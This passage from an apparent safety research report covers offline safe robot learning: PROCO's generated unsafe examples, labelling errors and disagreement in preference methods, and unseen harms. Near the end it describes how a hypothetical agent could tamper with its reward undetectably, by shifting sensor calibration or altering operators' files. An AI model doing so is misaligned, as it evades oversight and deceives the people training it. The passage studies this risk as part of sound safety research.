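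Careful data collection creates a further gap. If an operator stops a robot just before it hits something, the last recorded state is safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into a collision. An algorithm that sees only such recordings has no reason to treat that state as a problem. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, address this with PROCO, which generates the missing unsafe examples:

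1. A language model reads a description of the task and of the safety constraint, then writes a program that marks states as safe or unsafe. Its instructions are to be stricter than the constraint and to mark states close to a violation too.
2. PROCO tests the program on up to 100 recorded unsafe steps, all of which it should catch, and checks that it flags a reasonable share of the safe recordings. If the program fails, the language model revises it.
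3. A dynamics model learned from the recordings simulates short continuations from recorded states, and PROCO keeps those in which the program finds a violation.
4. A reachability calculation uses these examples to work out which recorded states lead unavoidably to a violation. An existing offline algorithm then trains a policy that avoids them.

The strict marking in the first step also limits the damage from errors in the dynamics model, because an unsafe zone that begins earlier takes fewer simulated steps to reach.

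Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated robot tasks after removing all unsafe steps from the training data. Trained on these data, FISOR, an offline algorithm built for strict constraints, had an average normalised cost of 10.7, where 1 is the limit, and exceeded the limit on every task. Adding PROCO lowered the average cost to 0.60 and kept the policy within the limit on 15 tasks, but it also lowered the average normalised reward from 0.50 to 0.14. The limit allows a total cost of 10 per episode, so a policy that counts as safe here may still commit some violations.

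PROCO relies on a person to describe the safety constraint. It uses a language model to translate that description into code and a dynamics model to find ways of violating the constraint. This largely removes the need for recorded accidents, but it requires someone to state in advance which states are unsafe, which this report assumes nobody can do. The code takes named quantities such as positions and speeds as input, and Xue and colleagues leave camera images to future work.

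### What the person cannot see

Some dangers give no visible warning. A robot may carry a porcelain cup over a stone floor a thousand times without dropping it, so every recording will show an intact cup. In the 3D arena of Rahtz and colleagues, careful recordings were enough because the edge was in view as the agent approached it. But a cup in a loosening grip may look just like one in a firm grip. If the world model's training data doesn't include breaking porcelain, the model may also generate a clip in which the cup lands on the stone in one piece. A person who knows that porcelain breaks can still mark the drop as unsafe, provided they are told to judge what would really happen and not what the clip shows.

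People also make mistakes about dangers they can see. Suppose a person using DROPJ marks the wrong segment as unsafe in one out of ten pairs that contain one unsafe segment. If these mistakes are random, their average effect on the training loss is the same as lowering the safety weight w_s from 1 to 0.9. The ideal gap in predicted return between the safe and the unsafe segment then falls from infinity to 2.20. When Kazantzidis and colleagues used a weight of 0.9 with correct answers and otherwise standard settings, the car spent 11.7% of its steps off the road instead of none. This is only a rough guide, since a network trained on 500 answers will not average out the mistakes evenly. Consistent errors, such as always overlooking small potholes, are worse because more answers reinforce them.

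Disagreement between people can also distort the reward. DROPJ's car stayed on the road with either labeller's answers, but people have little to disagree about when telling grass from road. They could disagree much more about how closely a car may pass a cyclist.

Suppose that 60% of people call a close pass unsafe, while the rest consider it safe and prefer it to a wide pass because it is faster. With DROPJ's usual weights, the average label in favour of the wide pass is

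0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7

and the ideal gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. An ordinary preference for faster driving produces a gap of 1.10. Pooling the answers would therefore give a manoeuvre that most people consider unsafe less weight than a mere preference for speed.

Skipping an unclear pair of clips, as DROPJ's labellers often did, is better than guessing, but it leaves the reward model without guidance on the scenes that are hardest to interpret.

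The most difficult harms are those a person would not recognise even in a perfect recording. In the arena with red blocks, tampering with the reward meant touching a large coloured object, which anyone could see. A machine might instead slightly shift a sensor's calibration or alter a file its operators rely on. The clip would look normal, the person would label it good, and the reward model would learn to favour the tampering if it led to better-looking results.

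One proposed response is assisted oversight, in which other AI systems help the person judge the agent's behaviour, for example by pointing out what looks suspicious. Most experiments with it have involved text and code. AI critics have helped people find errors they would otherwise have missed, but have also reported errors that were not there. The tests of ReQueST and DROPJ did not include such help, so its value for judging imagined robot behaviour is unknown. An assistant would also need information beyond the imagined clip, because the clip will not show a harm that the world model has left out.
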